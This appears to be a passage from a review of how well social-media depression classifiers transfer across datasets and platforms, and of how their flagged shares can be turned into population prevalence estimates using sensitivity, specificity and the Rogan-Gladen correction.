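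### Restricting a classifier to symptoms

Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent a classifier from learning the quirks of its training data. Their method reduces each post to nine numbers, one for each symptom in the PHQ-9 questionnaire. A post about a boy band should score near zero on all nine, so the classifier can't use it even if the band's fans are common among the training cases.

1. The researchers wrote text patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and searched for them in *SMHD* and in posts from 127 mental-health forums. They removed matches that were negated, hypothetical, cheerful or about someone else.
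2. They trained nine detectors on these posts, one for each symptom. The detectors use BERT, so they can also recognise phrases that aren't in the patterns.
3. They ran the detectors on each user's first 400 posts without any further adjustment.
4. A second model learned which sequences of symptom scores distinguished the users labelled as depressed from the controls.

For comparison, they also trained an unrestricted version, in which the second model received BERT's full representation of each post. They tested both versions on three Reddit datasets:

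- TRT, a new version of the dataset by Wolohan and colleagues, has 6,805 members of a depression forum and 57,155 controls from AskReddit.
- RSDD has about 107,000 controls in addition to its 9,000 disclosers, and excludes posts from mental-health forums.
- eRisk has 214 disclosers and 1,493 controls, and keeps those posts.

The table gives AUCs. The last column is for the unrestricted version when its training and test data came from the same dataset.

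| Trained on | Tested on | Unrestricted | Nine symptom scores | Unrestricted, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The average AUC across the six transfers was 0.80 for the unrestricted version and 0.83 for the symptom scores. Most of the improvement came from two transfers, TRT to RSDD and eRisk to TRT, and in one transfer the restriction made the result worse. Some of these differences are probably noise. If about a quarter of the eRisk users were in the test set, an AUC of 0.84 would have a margin of error of about 0.07. When both versions were trained and tested on the same dataset, the symptom scores did worse, with an average AUC of 0.88 compared with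 0.93 for the unrestricted version.

The last column is necessary because some datasets are harder than others. The unrestricted classifier trained on RSDD had an AUC of 0.86 on RSDD and 0.84 on eRisk. This small drop understates the accuracy lost in transfer because eRisk is an easier test, on which a classifier trained on eRisk reached 0.95.

A classifier can have a good AUC on a new dataset even if its old threshold no longer works. The unrestricted classifier trained on TRT had an AUC of 0.84 on eRisk but an F1 of only 0.15. Flagging everyone would give an F1 of about 0.22 if the test set had the same share of cases as the whole dataset. The classifier still ranked most cases above most controls, but its threshold was in the wrong place. With the symptom scores, F1 was 0.41. A misplaced threshold is relatively easy to fix, because moving it takes far fewer labelled people than training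 a new classifier.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how easily a classifier can pick up shortcuts. They added a tenth score and let training determine what it measured. With this score, the classifier trained on TRT improved from 0.92 to 0.95 on TRT but fell from 0.78 to 0.59 on RSDD. The researchers suggest that this happened because TRT's controls came from AskReddit, which has its own topics and style. For one depressed eRisk user, the posts that most influenced the unrestricted classifier expressed ordinary worries about life after college, while those that most influenced the symptom classifier were about low self-esteem and wanting life to end.

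The test labels in all three datasets came from self-disclosure or forum membership. Nobody filled in a PHQ-9 for the study, and the questionnaire only determined which features the classifier could use. A depressed person who never writes about symptoms would score near zero on all nine symptoms, and these datasets contain few such people labelled as depressed. On 900 posts labelled by human annotators, the symptom detectors' F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of pleasure to 0.87 for eating problems. Some errors came from remarks such as being unable to concentrate on a particular film.

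### Training on proxy labels and testing on questionnaires

Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, trained classifiers on people who had reported a diagnosis on social media, using only their posts from before the diagnosis. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may start writing about therapists and medication, and a classifier trained on those posts can learn to recognise conversations about mental health instead of symptoms. Training on pre-diagnosis posts improved the performance of many types of classifier on a survey-labelled dataset.

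This is stronger evidence of progress than an improvement on another self-disclosure dataset, because the survey labels don't depend on what people had posted. However, the method requires the date of each diagnosis, which many disclosures don't give.

Seth compared two questionnaires as sources of training labels. The test group was 218 consenting Facebook users who had completed the CES-D depression questionnaire. One classifier was trained on 500 other people who had taken the CES-D, and the other on 16,507 Facebook users who had taken a general personality test, with labels from its depression items. The personality-test classifier had the higher AUC, 0.64 against 0.59.

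If half of the 218 were depressed, the interval for the difference would be roughly −0.06 to 0.16, so the larger training set may not have been better. Still, training on a weaker label from thousands of people apparently worked no worse than training on the right label from hundreds. This was probably an easy transfer, because both groups were volunteers on the same platform who had answered questions about themselves. Seth also used tweets from 4,538 people who had described themselves as depressed, and reports a significant improvement from combining the predictions of classifiers trained on different sources.

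Whether extra data from elsewhere helps seems to depend on the task. *Hashtag Healthcare* (2017) found that training first on public tweets improved predictions of emotional valence, meaning how positive or negative a text is, in private mental-health journals from one institution. In *Detection of depression on social networks using transformers and ensembles* (2023), training first on a Twitter depression dataset did not improve results on Reddit posts, measured against the labels from a 2022 competition. "I feel awful" has negative valence in either a tweet or a diary, but a depression label can depend on who posted the text and how the researchers found them, so a classifier can learn patterns from one dataset that don't apply to another.

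### The same people on Facebook and in text messages

Most comparisons between platforms also compare different people. A classifier might do worse on Twitter than on Facebook because the Twitter users are younger or less willing to discuss their feelings. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, avoided this problem by collecting Facebook status updates and text messages from the same 120 people in the United States. The participants installed an app that recorded what they typed in text messages, and they completed the PHQ-9.

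Each person has one age, one history and one PHQ-9 score, so none of these can explain a difference between the two sources. Any error in the questionnaire also affects both comparisons. That leaves differences in what people write in each place, how they write it, and how much they write.

The participants used more words about leisure and positive feelings on Facebook, and more words like "you", "yes" and "thanks" in messages. The researchers then applied models that earlier teams had trained on Facebook posts and questionnaires. The table shows the correlations between the models' estimates and the participants' own answers.

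| Estimated trait and type of model | Facebook posts | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, word-based model | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Depression, language-model embeddings | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Stress, word-based model | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Stress, language-model embeddings | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Age, word-based model | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The drop for age was statistically significant, and so was the drop in accuracy for gender, from 91% to 80%. The differences for depression, stress and life satisfaction were not significant, and Liu, Giorgi and colleagues conclude that Facebook models can work on text messages.

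That conclusion is plausible for the word-based depression model, which kept about four-fifths of its correlation, but much less secure for the embeddings. With 120 people, the difference between two correlations of this size has a margin of error of up to about 0.24, though probably somewhat less because the same people were used for both, so the study could easily have missed a real loss. The correlation of 0.08 has a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.26, so the embeddings may have kept most of their accuracy or none of it.

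The participants also supplied less text in messages, with a median of about 3,600 words compared with 12,800 on Facebook. Shorter texts are noisier, which alone could lower a correlation. Cutting each person's Facebook posts to the length of their messages would have separated the effect of length from that of the platform.

The same threshold may also not work on both platforms, even if the correlations are similar. The researchers multiplied each word's weight in the depression model by the difference in its frequency between the platforms, to see which words raised or lowered the estimates. Contractions such as "I'm" were among the words that affected the estimates from text messages. If a word with a positive weight is more common in everyone's messages, it raises everyone's estimate by about the same amount. The correlation barely changes, but more people exceed a fixed threshold.

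In a separate test, the researchers trained new depression models on the 120 participants:

| Trained on | Correlation on Facebook posts | Correlation on text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Text messages | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Oddly, the model trained on messages did much better on Facebook posts than on messages. The amount of text and the test procedure may both have contributed. When a model was trained and tested on the same platform, the researchers left each person out of the training data before testing on that person. They don't mention doing this for the tests across platforms. If they didn't, the same people were in both the training and test data, which could have inflated the 0.32. The existing Facebook models don't have this problem because earlier studies trained them on other data.

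All 120 people had agreed to share their posts and private messages. The study provides some evidence about what happens when willing participants change platform, but none about people who would refuse or accounts that a keyword search would find.

### Donated accounts and suicide attempts

Transfer tests would be more informative if researchers could test their classifiers on people with clinical assessments, but few can get the data. In *On the State of Social Media Data for Mental Health Research*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze identified 102 datasets but found none with clinically derived labels that other researchers could access. They recommended sharing such data through secure computing environments.

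The 2021 Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych) tried this in a competition that MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*. Teams had to predict suicide attempts within 30 days and within six months, using Twitter posts that people had donated through OurDataHelps. According to the CLPsych (2021) task page, some of the posts came from people who had attempted or died by suicide, and others from controls. Teams worked inside a secure system at the University of Chicago and could not take the data away.

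A recorded attempt is a better label than a worrying tweet because it doesn't depend on what the person posted. But very few donors have attempted suicide, which limits how much the results can show. *Learning Models for Suicide Prediction from Social Media Posts* (Wang, 2021) reports an F1 of 0.741 and an F2 of 0.833 for the 30-day task, above the organisers' baseline. F2 gives more weight to sensitivity than F1 does. From these two scores, sensitivity works out to about 0.91 and positive predictive value to about 0.63.

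The smallest whole numbers that fit the reported results are 10 of 11 cases flagged, with six false alarms. If the test had only 11 cases, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 0.62 to 0.98. If it also had 11 controls, flagging all 22 people would have given the same F2 of 0.833 and an F1 of 0.667. Wang's team also tried several models, so the best result is probably a little too high.

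The teams had to predict outcomes for donors using other donors' data, so their scores are internal validation. The same arrangement could also be used to test transfer without releasing the data, if a team brought in a classifier trained on keyword-collected accounts and scored it on the donors' recorded outcomes. The test would still cover only people who had chosen to share an account, or whose families may have chosen to share it.

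### Newer language models

A high score on one dataset doesn't show what a language model has learned. *DECK* (2022) cites F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.85 from earlier studies that used BERT to detect depression, but notes that those studies had not checked whether BERT was learning the language of symptoms. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* reports a higher F1 of 0.918 for MentalBERT, with an AUC of 0.962. The paper's models consistently did worse on data from a different source, and older types of neural network were less robust than MentalBERT.

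Large language models that follow instructions need no labelled training set, so they may avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested an early version of this approach with GPT-3, released in 2020. They gave it four examples of depressed users' posts and four of controls' posts from one Reddit dataset, then tested it on 100 depressed users and 100 controls from another. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, while the symptom-based classifiers scored between 0.62 and 0.85. Labelling everyone as depressed would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of GPT-3's scores.

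That result is weak evidence about current models, and the comparison was uneven because the symptom-based classifiers could use hundreds of posts per person, whereas GPT-3 could accept only a short prompt. The test of GPT-5.6-luna described earlier used a much newer model, but it also took its labels from forum membership.

Instructions alone can't correct concept shift either. A model may correctly identify that a person is writing about exhaustion but be unable to estimate how often such people are depressed in a particular group. A prompt and threshold that work well in one group can fail in another.

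### Results by direction of transfer

The table compares these tests with the two studies that earlier sections covered in detail. Only the first row shows a classifier trained on participants and applied to a keyword-collected population, and nobody assessed the people in that population.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Test labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Participants to keyword-collected accounts* | | | | |
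| Saha and colleagues | Facebook posts and mood ratings from 23 students | Over 19,000 Twitter users | Almost certainly pseudo-labels | Unknown |
| *Keyword-collected accounts or other proxy labels to assessed people* | | | | |
| Ernala and colleagues | Twitter followers or disclosers | 29 patients and healthy volunteers | Clinical assessment | AUC from 0.80–0.95 to 0.20–0.51 |
| Liu, Biester and Mihalcea | People who reported a diagnosis online | A separate survey-based dataset | Survey | Better with pre-diagnosis posts; size not stated in the abstract |
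| *Participants to participants* | | | | |
| Liu, Giorgi and colleagues | Facebook posts and questionnaires | Text messages from 120 people | PHQ-9 | Correlation of 0.29, against 0.36 on the same people's Facebook posts |
| Seth | 16,507 Facebook users who took a personality test | 218 Facebook users | CES-D | AUC of 0.64, against 0.59 after training on 500 CES-D participants |
| *Proxy labels to proxy labels* | | | | |
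| Harrigian and colleagues (2020) | Twitter or Reddit users | Users of the other platform | Self-disclosure or forum membership | "Substantial loss" |
| Nguyen and colleagues, unrestricted | Members of a Reddit depression forum | Reddit disclosers (RSDD) | Self-disclosure | AUC from 0.98 to 0.66 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, symptom scores | Members of a Reddit depression forum | Reddit disclosers (RSDD) | Self-disclosure | AUC from 0.92 to 0.78 |

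## From individual scores to rates in a general population

Even if a classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity in a new population, its positive predictive value falls where the condition is less common. In a general population, most of the people it flags may be healthy, and it can flag several times as many people as are ill.

### False alarms when a condition is uncommon

If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of people who have the condition, the positive predictive value is

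sensitivity × π / ( sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) )

The table applies this to 1,000 people and a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80.

| Prevalence | Cases flagged | Healthy people flagged | Total flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 320 | 50% |
| 8% | 64 | 184 | 248 | 26% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 206 | 4% |

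Aguirre and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of American adults have depression. At that rate, about one in four people flagged by the classifier is depressed, compared with four in five in a balanced test sample.

If the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow normal curves of equal width, raising the threshold until specificity reaches 0.95 lowers sensitivity to about 0.51. Among 1,000 people with 8% prevalence, the classifier would then flag 87 people instead of 248, and 47% of those flagged would be depressed. It would also miss 39 of the 80 depressed people instead of 16.

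The share of people flagged is also a poor measure of prevalence. It falls only from 24.8% to 20.6% when prevalence drops from 8% to 1%, because healthy people make up most of those flagged in both rows.

### Correcting the share flagged

Researchers who know a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share flagged to the prevalence. The flagged group consists of true cases and false alarms:

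share flagged = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 8% row above, the formula gives (0.248 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.08, the correct rate. It estimates how many people are depressed but doesn't identify which of the 248 people flagged are depressed.

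The Rogan-Gladen estimator works only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity still hold in the new population, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues stress in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In every row of the next table, the true prevalence is 8% and the sensitivity is 0.80. The true specificity differs between rows, but the correction always uses an assumed value of 0.80.

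| True specificity in the new population | Share flagged | Corrected estimate of prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 15.6% | −7.3% |
| 0.85 | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.75 | 29.4% | 15.7% |
| 0.70 | 34.0% | 23.3% |

A drop in specificity from 0.80 to 0.75 nearly doubles the estimate, from 8.0% to 15.7%. The same drop in sensitivity would lower it only to 7.3%, because few people have the condition. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible value such as −7.3% shows that the assumed figures don't fit the data. An estimate of 15.7% doesn't reveal the error, because it looks like a plausible rate of depression.

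### How many assessed people the correction needs

Even if specificity doesn't change, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of healthy people. As an earlier section showed, 12 correct results among 15 controls are compatible with a specificity anywhere from 0.55 to 0.93. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula shows how this uncertainty carries over to the prevalence. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and share flagged p, the variance of the corrected estimate is

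( p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r ) / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of accounts scored, m the number of assessed cases and r the number of assessed controls. The table uses the same classifier, a prevalence of 8% and 10,000 scored accounts.

| Assessed cases and controls | 95% margin of error for prevalence |
|---|---|
| 15 of each | ±31 points |
| 100 of each | ±12 points |
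| 1,000 of each | ±4 points |
| 10,000 of each | ±2 points |

With 15 assessed cases and 15 controls, uncertainty about specificity accounts for 99% of the variance. Scoring more accounts barely reduces the margin of error. Even with 1,000 assessed cases and 1,000 controls, increasing the scored accounts from 10,000 to a million would reduce the margin only from 4.1 to 3.8 points.

Medical tests have the same problem. In an example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

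*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) examined a controversial survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 people, 50 (1.5%) tested positive, and the original report estimated a county rate of 2.5% to 4.2% after demographic adjustment. The test had correctly cleared 399 of 401 people known to be negative, but a slightly lower specificity could have produced all 50 positives. When the reanalysis included this uncertainty, without the demographic adjustment, the interval ran from 0% to 1.8%.

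They also note that estimates of the test's specificity from 13 studies varied too much for the true value to be constant. If a laboratory test's specificity varies between groups of people, researchers have little reason to expect a text classifier's specificity to be the same for study volunteers and other social media users.

### Flagged shares without a denominator

Prevalence is the number of cases divided by the number of people in a defined population. A keyword search finds only people who used the searched words, so the size and make-up of the rest of the population remain unknown.

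Suppose a city has 100,000 Twitter users, of whom 2,000 tweet the word "depression" in March. A classifier flags 900 of them, or 45%, but that rate applies only to people who used the word. Dividing by all 100,000 users gives 0.9%, which is wrong too because it assumes that everyone who didn't use the word is healthy. In Kelley and colleagues' participant sample, about half the people above the depression cut-off had not used such a word all year.

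Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If a celebrity discloses depression in April, another 6,000 people might use the word, mostly to comment on the news. Suppose the classifier flags the same 900 people as before and 10% of these newcomers. The number flagged would rise from 900 to 1,500 and the share flagged would fall from 45% to 19%, even if the number of depressed people in the city had not changed.

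The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this, because even with the right sensitivity and specificity, it would only estimate how common depression is among people who tweet the word. Extending the result to the city would require knowing how likely depressed and healthy people each are to appear in the search results, which depends on the stages of selection described earlier.

### A random sample of Twitter users

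Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019), in *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, sampled Twitter users at random before looking for signs of illness. They kept about 48,000 whose profiles indicated they lived in the United States. The share of this cohort that a classifier flags therefore has at least a known denominator.

The classifiers were trained on keyword-collected data. The cases were 327 Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 246 who had disclosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and each group had an equal number of controls matched on age and gender. Nobody assessed the 48,000 people in the cohort, so the only check was a comparison with official statistics.

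| Condition | Share of the cohort flagged | Official prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 30.2% | 6.7% |
| PTSD | 30.8% | 3.6% |

Amir and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may also detect mild depression that no doctor would diagnose. They add that the official figures were old and that they had not adjusted the cohort to match the US population. The cohort overrepresented young adults and heavily underrepresented teenagers.

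False alarms alone could explain the gap. If 6.7% of the cohort were depressed, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.73 would flag about 30% of the cohort, and only about 18% of the people flagged would be depressed. The paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't apply the correction. Demographic adjustment alone probably couldn't close the gap, because it only reweights the share flagged in each group. The adjusted rate could reach 6.7% only if the classifier had flagged 6.7% or less of at least one group.

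Amir and colleagues put more weight on differences between groups. They used other classifiers to infer each person's age, gender and ethnicity, though the average F1 was only 0.28 for age and 0.41 for ethnicity. The patterns by age and gender resembled those in official statistics, with more depression among younger people and higher rates of both conditions among women. But the classifiers flagged Black and Hispanic users more often than white users, whereas the official statistics showed higher rates among white people.

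Unequal access to diagnosis might contribute to the gap between groups, but Amir and colleagues also mention that classifiers trained mostly on white users may react to other groups' dialects. A modest difference in specificity would be enough to produce a gap. If 8% of each group were depressed and sensitivity were 0.80 in both, a classifier with a specificity of 0.80 in one group and 0.70 in the other would flag 25% of the first and 34% of the second.

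### Which errors cancel in an average

Researchers who track mental health by region often accept that a classifier is unreliable for individuals, but argue that its errors cancel when they average thousands of people. This is true when the error for one person is unrelated to the error for another. For example, a classifier might label a healthy person depressed because they write song lyrics, and a depressed person healthy because they post only about football.

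Averaging can turn a very weak individual measure into a good regional one. Suppose a classifier as weak as the one Kelley and colleagues tested, with a correlation of 0.16 in individuals, scores people in many regions, and the standard deviation of true averages between regions is one-tenth of that between individuals. The second column below shows the expected correlation between estimated and true regional averages. The third shows the same correlation when regional habits of speech also shift everyone's score in a region by the same amount. These shifts have a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 1 for individual scores.

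| Users per region | Unrelated errors only | With regional habits of speech |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 1 | 0.47 |

A shared error this small would be almost invisible in a test on individuals, but it limits the regional correlation to 0.47 however many people the researchers add. Whether an error cancels also depends on the comparison:

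| Source of error | Level in one region | Difference between regions | Change over time in one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's hobbies or bad week | Averages out | Averages out | Averages out |
| The same false-alarm rate everywhere | Remains | Cancels | Cancels |
| Regional dialect or culture | Remains | Remains | Cancels if it is stable |
| The kinds of people who use the platform | Remains | Remains if regions differ | Cancels if it is stable |
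| A news event that changes what everyone writes about | Remains | Mostly cancels | Remains |

Subtracting one region's flagged share from another's cancels out a constant false-alarm rate, but the result still understates the true difference in depression rates. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, regions with depression rates of 8% and 12% would have flagged shares of 24.8% and 27.2%, a difference of 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.

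Errors linked to ethnicity can also remain after averaging, because regions differ in their ethnic makeup. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues trained separate models on language from Black and white people. According to figures reproduced by Wang (2024) in *Large language models for depression prediction*, the predictions of the model trained on white people correlated with depression at 0.39 in a white test group and 0.13 in a Black one. The model trained on Black people also had a correlation of 0.13 in the Black test group. An average based on such a model would be less informative about depression in a mostly Black county than in a mostly white one.

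### From surveyed crowdworkers to US states

De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013), in *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, applied a classifier trained on participants to tweets from the general public. They paid 1,583 crowdworkers to complete the CES-D depression questionnaire. Of these, 637 shared their Twitter names, and 489 remained after further checks. The training data came from 117 people with high scores and a reported recent history of clinical depression, and from 157 people with very low scores. It therefore excluded people between these two groups, who are harder to classify and common in any general population.

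The classifier labelled posts rather than people. Every tweet that a depressed participant wrote in the three months after the onset of depression counted as "depression-indicative", including one about being happy with a new job. Cross-validation accuracy was about 73%. De Choudhury and colleagues describe a random split and don't mention keeping each author's tweets together. Since the features included the author's follower count, the classifier may have learned to identify some authors.

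They then labelled millions of public tweets and calculated a daily index:

(D − average D)/(standard deviation of D) − (S − average S)/(standard deviation of S)

D is the number of depression-indicative posts that day, and S is the number of other posts. The averages come from an earlier period. If D is 1,200 on a day when 1,000 is normal and the standard deviation is 100, the first part is 2. If S is half a standard deviation above normal, subtracting 0.5 gives an index of 1.5. The index measures departures from normal, so a steady rate of false alarms largely cancels out, but it can't show what percentage of people are depressed.

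The state-level test used about 132 million tweets from the second half of 2010, which the researchers assigned to states using the locations in users' profiles. The index's correlation with depression rates from a 2008 telephone survey was 0.51 (95% interval roughly 0.27 to 0.69, based on 50 states). The index therefore gives some information about which states have more depression, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variation between states unexplained.

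De Choudhury and colleagues noticed that the index seemed to overestimate depression in more cities than it underestimated, and suggested that people are generally more negative on Twitter. The overestimate was also larger for women, possibly because women express more emotion, and this difference would bias comparisons between men and women.

### When more tweets give the wrong answer

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) found a shared error large enough to reverse the results. The study compared over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million responses to Gallup surveys. Counties whose tweets contained more positive-emotion words from LIWC tended to have lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same questions, use of these words had a weak positive correlation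 with well-being.

The common words "lol", "love" and "good" caused much of the problem. They made up about a quarter of all the positive-emotion words, and people used them more in poorer counties with lower well-being. Removing them changed the correlation between positive-emotion words and happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Reweighting the samples by age, gender, income and education changed the correlations by less than 0.10, because it doesn't correct for differences in what "lol" means from place to place.

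Models that learned their word weights from data did better, and those trained directly on county surveys reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the survey measures. But adjusting for county income and education greatly reduced most associations between language and well-being. Many of the methods may therefore have been measuring how prosperous a county was, which would make them less useful for finding places where well-being is unexpectedly low.

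### County estimates of depression and anxiety

*Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) estimated depression and anxiety for US counties week by week. It used about a billion tweets that 2.2 million people posted in 2019 and 2020, without selecting them by keyword. An earlier version of the study (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2023) has slightly different figures.

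Their method includes several protections against the errors above:

1. They removed retweets, duplicates and posts with links, so that most of the remaining text was people's own writing.
2. They started from word-weight models trained on Facebook posts, dropped words that people used very differently on Twitter, and retrained the models on the rest. This cut the vocabulary from 7,680 words to 5,469.
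3. They scored each person who had posted at least three times that week, on a scale from 0 to 5, so prolific users didn't dominate.
4. They weighted people by estimated demographics to resemble the county's population, then averaged the scores.

To measure reliability, the researchers split each county's users into random halves and compared the averages. With at least 200 users, the halves usually differed by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, so individual errors had largely averaged out. The comparison can't detect errors shared by both halves, because their users live in the same county and speak the same dialect. In the 2023 version, weekly county averages for depression had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, so even a small regional difference in word use could change how the counties ranked.

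Gallup's surveys, which asked people about sadness and worry for 22 weeks in 2020, provide a better test. Nationally, the weekly correlation was 0.34 between estimated depression and reported sadness, and 0.67 between estimated anxiety and reported worry. If the weeks were independent, the 95% intervals would be about −0.10 to 0.67 for depression and 0.35 to 0.85 for anxiety. The evidence is therefore considerably stronger for anxiety.

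Agreement was weaker for smaller areas. In the 2023 version, the coefficient linking weekly estimates of depression to sadness fell from 0.58 for the nation to 0.25 for individual counties. The coefficient for anxiety and worry fell from 1.58 to 0.37. Mangalik and colleagues suggest that the county estimates may capture local changes that don't follow national trends. Noise in the survey is another likely reason, since Gallup collected about 4,600 responses a week from 2,617 counties, fewer than two per county on average. The researchers could use only 132 of those counties in this comparison.

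The county analysis removed stable differences between counties, so a constant regional dialect can't explain the remaining agreement, but a news event could. For example, estimated depression and the survey measures both rose after the murder of George Floyd, but people can feel sad about a killing and write about it without becoming clinically depressed. Mangalik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether someone who uses depressive language meets the criteria for depression. Their estimates are best read as an index of distress, and a county's score can't be converted into the percentage of residents who are depressed.

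The World Happiness Report (2023) similarly describes the field's current comparisons between regions as robust and its estimates of change over time as only starting to become stable.

### A language model and 470,000 Reddit posts

In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gulino and Petrucci used a newer kind of classifier on a sample without a population denominator. They collected 469,692 posts from four Reddit forums on depression, anxiety, mental health in general and the partners of depressed people. Gemma 3, an openly available language model, classified whether each post expressed any of eight emotions, using instructions alone.

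The severity score adds three points for suicidal intent, two each for hopelessness and worthlessness, and one each for sadness, loneliness, emptiness, anger and cognitive dysfunction. Gulino and Petrucci call a score of 7 or more "severe depression". A single post that expresses sadness, loneliness, emptiness, hopelessness and worthlessness reaches that level, even if its author feels better the next morning.

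Gulino and Petrucci tested the model on posts from a separate Reddit dataset, in which human annotators had labelled the same eight emotions. Its F1 was 0.75 across all labels, compared with 0.80 for the best model trained on that dataset, which shows that it recognises the emotions fairly well. Nobody compared the severity score with a questionnaire or interview. Gulino and Petrucci cite the high rate of suicidal intent among posts scoring above 7 as support for the score, but suicidal intent itself adds three points to the score, which makes that result almost inevitable.

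About 43% of posts in the depression forum scored 7 or more, compared with 3% in the anxiety forum. These are shares of posts, so they overweight frequent posters and omit members who only read. Counting each poster once would still describe only people who chose to write in a depression forum. Average scores rose moderately in early 2025, which could mean that members felt worse or that different people had started posting. Gulino and Petrucci acknowledge that the forums attract people who are already distressed. A more accurate language model would reduce errors in scoring individual posts, but the data would still leave out people who don't post in these forums.

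### Rare crises among chatbot users

A chatbot company knows how many users it has, but it may be looking for much rarer events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose 700 in every million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.999. It would flag 560 of them and about 1,000 other users, or 0.16% of all users, which is more than twice the true rate. Confirming that a detector is this specific requires a large test, because even zero false alarms among 3,000 unaffected users would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't report its detector's sensitivity or specificity,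 but it says that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.
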